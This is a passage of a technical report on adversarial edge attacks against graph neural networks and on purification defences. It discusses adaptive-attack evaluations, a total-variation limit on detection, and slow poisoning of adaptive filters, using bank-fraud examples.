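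Accidental gaps are much easier to fill than those an attacker makes. If a faulty system loses 10% of a bank's records at random, a tenant with twelve rent payments loses about one, and the chance of losing all twelve is one in a trillion. An attacker who deletes the same share of records can remove all twelve payments and leave the records of nine other tenants untouched. Testing restoration against that attacker would require deleting edges with an attack such as HIA, counting how many of the edges proposed for restoration are correct, and retraining the model on the repaired graph.

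## Attackers who know the purification method

T-SPEAR, HIA and LoReTTA are fixed attacks that do not check their edits against a filter. Pal and colleagues describe their setting as a strict black box, and *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* lists HIA's ability to work without access to the victim model as an advantage. Many real attackers work under such conditions, but withstanding attacks designed without regard to the purifier is a fairly easy test.

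This is because robustness concerns the worst case. If acc(A′) is a model's accuracy after a defence has processed the attacked graph A′, the robustness within a given budget is

min over A′ within the budget of acc(A′)

Each attack tried gives one value of acc(A′), which is only an upper bound on robustness. Suppose a filter neutralises 99.9% of a million possible ways to make five edits. A fixed attack may well use one of the neutralised ways, and the defence will then look nearly perfect, but an attacker who knows the filter will search the remaining thousand.

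### Seven static defences under adaptive attack

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Felix Mujkanovic and three colleagues measured how much an attacker's knowledge of the defence matters for static graphs. They sorted 49 published defences by type and selected seven, usually the most cited of their type, before running any experiments. Almost none of the 49 had been tested against an adaptive attack, one designed with the specific defence in mind.

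Three of the seven defences are the static purifiers from the start of this report: Jaccard filtering, low-rank approximation (SVD-GCN) and GNNGuard's cosine filtering. ProGNN learns a cleaner adjacency matrix together with the classifier. GRAND trains on randomly altered node features. RGCN represents nodes as probability distributions and gives less weight to the uncertain parts. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over a node's neighbours with a smooth version of the median, which outliers affect less.

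The attacker in these tests knows everything, including the model's parameters and the defence. The team designed a separate attack for each defence, taking that defence into account when searching for harmful edits. Using the citation networks Cora ML and Citeseer, they attacked both before and after training. Some attacks targeted the whole test set and could change up to 15% of the edges, while others targeted single nodes and could make up to twice as many edits as the node had links.

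The team favoured the defences by retuning them for robustness when the original settings turned out to be fragile, without giving up accuracy on clean data. They also tuned the undefended graph convolutional network (GCN) baseline. To be fair to the attacker, they kept the most damaging result at each budget, including results from attacks designed for other defences.

A defence can look robust simply by ignoring the graph. For attacks on the whole test set, Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore compared each model with a classifier that uses only node features. Their score is the area between the two accuracy curves, up to the attack budget at which the features-only classifier becomes more accurate. A score of zero means the model has no advantage over that classifier.

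Adaptive attacks lowered robustness scores by a relative 40% on average compared with fixed attacks, equivalent to a drop from 0.50 to 0.30. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the rest did about as well as it did. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their original papers reported.

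SVD-GCN did worst, falling below 24% accuracy on Cora ML when 2% of the edges were changed. It had looked strong against Nettack because that attack uses much of its budget on edges that the low-rank approximation removes. The team took about three days to develop a first working attack on SVD-GCN and half an hour to develop one on the Jaccard filter.

No single attack works best against every defence. Links to well-connected nodes were particularly effective against SVD-GCN, while deletions were unusually helpful against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack designed for a model damaged it more than any attack designed for another model. The team published its attacked graphs as a minimum test for new defences, but warned that SVD-GCN would partly pass if the graphs designed for it were left out.

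### A benchmark without fully adaptive attacks

Four years later, researchers still usually test defences against fixed attacks. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments on static graphs, using seven attacks on both undefended and defended models. They cite the earlier warning but leave fully adaptive attacks out of scope, arguing that in practice neither side knows the other's model or strategy.

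GNNGuard was the best defence on three citation networks against typical existing attacks limited to one edit per target node. These attacks changed a correct prediction in 5.01% of cases when made after training and in 5.92% when made before it. Mujkanovic's team did not find GNNGuard among the defences that kept an advantage, but their result describes an attacker who has studied GNNGuard, so the two results are compatible.

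Other findings suggest that the fixed attacks in the benchmark were not very demanding. Ngo and colleagues included a simple attack, L¹D-RND, that picks nodes by their degree and features without any optimisation. It ranked last against undefended models on the citation networks, but against defended models it was the most effective attack in 19 of 45 settings when applied after training and in 18 of 45 when applied before. The optimised attacks evidently lose much of their advantage when the model they target differs from the one they were optimised on.

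On Chameleon, a network in which linked nodes often belong to different classes, GNNGuard deleted every edge. All the attacks then had a success rate of zero, because no links were left through which an edit could change a prediction. That rate makes the defence look perfect, but a comparison with a graph-free classifier, like the one in the earlier study, would show that it had discarded the network's structure.

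The benchmark does include one adaptive attack, a version of PR-BCD aimed at the defended model. Ngo's team tried it on two defences, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN (another name for RGCN), and found little difference from the fixed version. In some settings the adaptive version was clearly weaker. With two edits per node on Cora, made after training, it changed 49.3% of RobustGCN's correct predictions, while the fixed version changed 58.0%. (One table caption swaps the labels of the two versions, but the main text and another caption agree on which is which.)

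An attacker who knows the defence can still use the fixed attack, so a well-executed adaptive attack should never do worse than the fixed one. These results therefore reflect how well PR-BCD searched for edits more than how robust the two defences are.

### ProGAP's adaptive test

In *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) present ProGAP, a static purifier that learns from known perturbations. They attack a clean network with projected gradient descent, label the inserted edges and train a detector to recognise them. The detector combines a graph neural network's score with the cosine similarity of the endpoints' features.

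ProGAP adapts to another network by learning two small vectors while leaving the detector unchanged. One vector adjusts the features of nodes in poorly connected neighbourhoods, and the other does the same around nodes that differ from their neighbours. ProGAP then deletes every edge whose score falls below a threshold.

A detector trained on the edges of one attack could learn to recognise mainly that attack. GPR-GAE, the auto-encoder purifier from the previous section, instead trains on random edits with a large budget, so it learns to repair many kinds of damage. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* also withholds the validation and test nodes during training, to prevent the purifier from succeeding by memorising the clean graph.

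ProGAP did transfer to other fixed attacks. The table gives classification accuracy on three of the four datasets at a 25% perturbation rate, with GraD as an example of a fixed attack. The clean and GraD figures for ProGAP come from the version whose detector was trained on PubMed.

| Dataset | GCN, clean | GCN, GraD | GCN, adaptive poisoning | ProGAP, clean | ProGAP, GraD | ProGAP, adaptive poisoning |
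|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 73.2% | 53.8% | 45.6% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 67.7% |
| Cora ML | 83.9% | 50.1% | 64.8% | 82.0% | 79.1% | 75.6% |
| PubMed | 84.0% | 74.9% | 82.5% | 85.3% | 82.3% | 84.6% |

ProGAP lowers accuracy on clean data by at most about two points here and recovers most of the accuracy lost to GraD. The adaptive columns are harder to interpret because Xue and colleagues don't give the adaptive attack's budget, and on Cora ML and PubMed it hurts the undefended GCN much less than GraD does. On PubMed it barely lowers the GCN's accuracy.

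Their result for SVD-GCN is a stronger reason for doubt. On Cora ML, SVD-GCN scored 67.4% under their adaptive poisoning attack and 65.8% under the evasion version, while Mujkanovic's team had pushed it below 24% by changing 2% of the edges. The attack budget in the ProGAP test can't have been negligible, because the undefended GCN lost 19 points. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, but more likely the attack was poorly fitted to SVD-GCN.

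The attack may not have been tailored to ProGAP either. Xue and colleagues give the attacker full access to the detector and the learned vectors, but they say the experiment uses attacks that target "classical defenses" and don't explain how they adapted them. The test is a welcome addition to the fixed attacks, but it does not establish that ProGAP resists an attacker who makes full use of that access.

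### No adaptive test found for temporal purifiers

A literature search found no adaptive attack on a temporal purifier, though one may exist. The known methods were tested under easier conditions. Jo and colleagues tested TiGer only on random noise. *Less Can Be More* (2023) presents a method that learns to prune dynamic graphs, and tests it by adding edges with random endpoints, features and timestamps, up to one for every genuine edge. *Towards Adaptive Neighborhood for Advancing Temporal Interaction Graph Modeling* (2024) replaces 10% to 50% of the links with random ones, and reports that its method, SEAN, reduces the attention models give to the false neighbours.

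T-SHIELD, from Lee and colleagues, has faced the hardest tests of the temporal purifiers, but those too used only fixed attacks.

An adaptive test of T-SHIELD would give the attacker a copy of the whole defence, including its thresholds. The attacker could then try to keep planted edges above the threshold and to lower the scores of genuine edges so that the filter deletes them. Lowering genuine edges' scores may be more dangerous if LoReTTA did cause the collapse that Pal and colleagues report. A good test would search for the most damaging mix of the two, keep T-SPEAR and LoReTTA as fallbacks, and compare the result with an undefended TGN under its own strongest attack.

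Such a search would take a lot of computation, because the attacker has to account for the whole training process: each planted edge changes how the filter trains, which changes the scores of the other edges. Random variation between training runs makes the search harder but may not offer much protection. Some edits against ProGNN worked only when it was trained with one particular random seed, and Mujkanovic's team avoided this problem by planning edits against several trained copies.

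Real attackers rarely know everything, as Ngo and colleagues say, but secrecy is weak protection when the methods are published. A fraudster can also learn by sending small payments and noting which ones the bank holds back. A purifier that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand a partly informed one with the same budget, but withstanding a partly informed attacker doesn't show that it would withstand a fully informed one.

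### How well any detector can do

There is a limit to detection that does not depend on the method. Let x stand for everything a detector can use to judge an edge, such as its endpoints, time, features and history. P(x) is the share of planted edges of type x, and Q(x) is the share of genuine ones. If the detector flags the types in a set S, its true-positive rate (TPR, another name for recall) and its false-positive rate (FPR, the share of genuine edges it flags) differ by

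TPR − FPR = Σ over x in S of [ P(x) − Q(x) ]

This sum is largest if S contains exactly the types that are more common among planted edges. P and Q both add up to 1, so the positive differences between them have the same total as the negative ones. The maximum is therefore half the sum of all the absolute differences, which mathematicians call the total variation distance (TV):

TPR − FPR ≤ TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

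A detector that makes some of its decisions at random only averages over such sets, so it can't beat the limit either. Here is an invented example with three types of payment:

| Type of payment | Genuine | Planted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat contact | 70% | 40% | −30 points |
| New contact, shared neighbours | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| New contact, no shared neighbours | 10% | 25% | +15 points |

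The total variation distance is 0.30, which is the largest possible gap between the shares of planted and genuine edges that a detector flags. Flagging all new contacts reaches this limit, catching 60% of the planted edges and 30% of the genuine ones. With 1,000 genuine edges and 100 planted ones, it would delete 60 planted and 300 genuine edges, a precision of 17%. Flagging only new contacts without shared neighbours would delete 25 planted and 100 genuine edges. This narrows the gap to 15 percentage points but raises precision to 20%, so the detector with the largest gap is not always the best filter.

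The same limit applies at every threshold, so it also caps the AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

At a distance of 0.30 between planted and genuine edges, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.755. Applying the formula in reverse, T-SHIELD's AUROC of 0.864 against T-SPEAR on Wikipedia implies a distance of at least 0.48. T-SPEAR therefore leaves plenty of room for an adaptive attacker to make planted edges look more normal. If the attacker could reduce the distance to 0.10, the best possible AUROC would be 0.595.

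In practice, detectors usually fall short of the limit because reaching it requires knowing both distributions, and the defender knows neither. An adaptive attacker can also choose P after studying the detector.

The limit in this example applies to edges judged one at a time, but groups of edges carry more information. Suppose a fake account makes 20 planted payments and an honest one makes 20 genuine payments, each drawn independently from the table. The fake account has at least ten new contacts in 87% of cases, and the honest one in only 5%. This gap is 82 percentage points, compared with a limit of 30 for a single payment. An attacker can avoid leaving this evidence by spreading the planted edges over many accounts.

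### What staying plausible costs the attacker

A filter may still be useful against an attacker who knows how it works, even if it never catches a planted edge. To get past the filter, the attacker has to choose plausible edges, and these may do less damage.

This reply has some mathematical support. If genuine edges have distribution Q, planted edges have distribution P, and planted edges make up a share π of the record, then the record's distribution is (1 − π)Q + πP. Its total variation distance from Q is π · TV(P, Q). At p = 0.3, planted edges are 23% of the record, so a distance of 0.48 between planted and genuine edges shifts the record as a whole by 0.11. If the attacker reduces that distance to 0.10 to avoid detection, the shift falls to 0.023. For a fixed model whose loss on each edge lies between 0 and 1, the average loss can't change by more than this shift.

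Training weakens the guarantee because it changes the model, and a small change in the data can sometimes produce a larger change in the model's predictions. The guarantee is also weaker because averages can hide a targeted attack. A hundred planted payments are a tiny part of a bank's records, but they may be most of the history of the five accounts whose risk scores the fraudster wants to change.

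In experiments on static graphs, the edges that SVD-GCN keeps were more than enough for an attacker to break it. Mujkanovic and colleagues also point to earlier work in which requiring attackers to keep the distribution of node degrees almost unchanged hardly weakened their attacks. They argue that such a constraint acts like a weak additional defence.

Whether temporal plausibility is more restrictive is an open question, but it can be measured. On Wikipedia, T-SPEAR at p = 0.3 lowers the MRR of an undefended TGN by 20.5 points. By the rough estimate given earlier, T-SHIELD's filter lowers MRR by about 2.8 points on clean data. If an attacker limited to edges that pass the filter could lower it by another 12 points, the total loss would be about 14.8, so the filter would help during an attack even though it removed none of the planted edges. If the attacker could lower it by another 18,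 the total would be about 20.8, slightly worse than with no filter. A full comparison would need the strongest attack on each model, and T-SPEAR is not the strongest against undefended TGN.

### Slow poisoning and genuine upheaval

If a purifier keeps learning, an attacker can also change what it treats as normal. In a classic example from network security, *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein and colleagues studied a detector that learned the main patterns of traffic on a backbone network and raised an alarm when traffic departed from them. Attackers who added traffic during training could make the detector miss a later attack, and they could keep each change small by spreading the additions over several weeks. To counter this, the paper proposed a version of the detector based on robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values.

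A simple model shows how the same thing could happen to a purifier. Suppose a bank normally sees 100 first payments a month between two groups of customers. Its filter accepts up to 20% more than the norm N and discards the rest. After each month, it updates the norm using only what it accepted:

N_new = (1 − a) · N + a · accepted

Here a is the weight of the newest month. An attacker who always stays at the upper limit raises the norm by a factor of 1 + 0.2a per month, or 10% a month at a = 0.5, without having any edges removed. The filter would reject most of a sudden jump to 300 payments, but it would accept the same 300 in the eleventh month of a gradual rise.

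Now suppose that there is no attacker and that genuine payments jump to 300 a month because one group's employer has taken over the other's. The filter has no way to tell this from an attack, and the norm rises at the same speed as before:

| Weight of the newest month (a) | Maximum rise in the norm | Months until the filter accepts all 300 | Genuine payments discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% a month | 19 | about 2,040 |
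| 0.5 | 10% a month | 10 | about 1,090 |
| 1 | 20% a month | 6 | about 610 |

A filter that adapts slowly holds back a patient attacker for longer, but it also discards more of a genuine change. No value of a solves both problems, because the rule uses only the number of payments. Judging individual edges, as T-SHIELD and TiGer do, gives the filter more information, but the trade-off remains for any planted edges that resemble a genuine new trend.

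TiGer seems more exposed to slow poisoning than T-SHIELD, because every edge that survives one step becomes part of the trusted history for the next. T-SHIELD reconsiders the whole record during training, but that record may already contain months of planted edges. Robust statistics help most when a minority of the data is bad. For monthly counts of 100, 102, 98, 101 and 400, the mean is about 160 and the median is 101. But if the attacker raises every month's count a little, the median rises too.

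An old, trusted copy of the network is a better reference for detecting slow changes, because a rise from the usual 100 payments to 300 stands out no matter how gradual it was. But a network that grows by 5% a month will be about 80% larger after a year, so the defender has to decide which part of the difference is real growth.

The published tests of T-SHIELD and TiGer add false edges to existing records and do not examine periods of genuine upheaval separately. The closest evidence is from static graphs. GNNGuard deleted every edge on Chameleon, where genuine links don't fit the filter's assumption. A crisis or a wave of new users could cause a milder failure in a temporal filter, because many genuine edges would suddenly have little support in the past.

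A threshold filter can delete many more payments than usual during a genuine surge. Suppose it drops 5% of payments between established accounts and 40% of payments by newcomers. In an ordinary month with 900 payments between established accounts and 100 by newcomers, it deletes 85 payments, or 8.5%. If a merger raises the newcomers' payments to 900, it deletes 405 of 1,800, or 22.5%. A purifier with a fixed count, like TiGer, would delete no more than usual. The fixed count protects the network in this case, but it makes the purifier weak against a sudden attack.

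Deletion can also prolong the problem, as with the Wikipedia editor who changes fields, because each deleted payment is missing from the history that would support the next one. A bank could turn the filter off whenever the share of suspicious edges jumps, but an attacker who knew this rule could add enough suspicious edges to trigger it.

Quarantine is a safer option. The bank would leave suspicious edges out of training for a while and score them again once more payments have arrived. Repeated salary payments, for example, would soon support the edge between an employer and a new employee. An attacker could repeat planted payments too, but if an edge needs three payments to leave quarantine, an attacker limited to 300 payments could create only 100 false relationships instead of 300.
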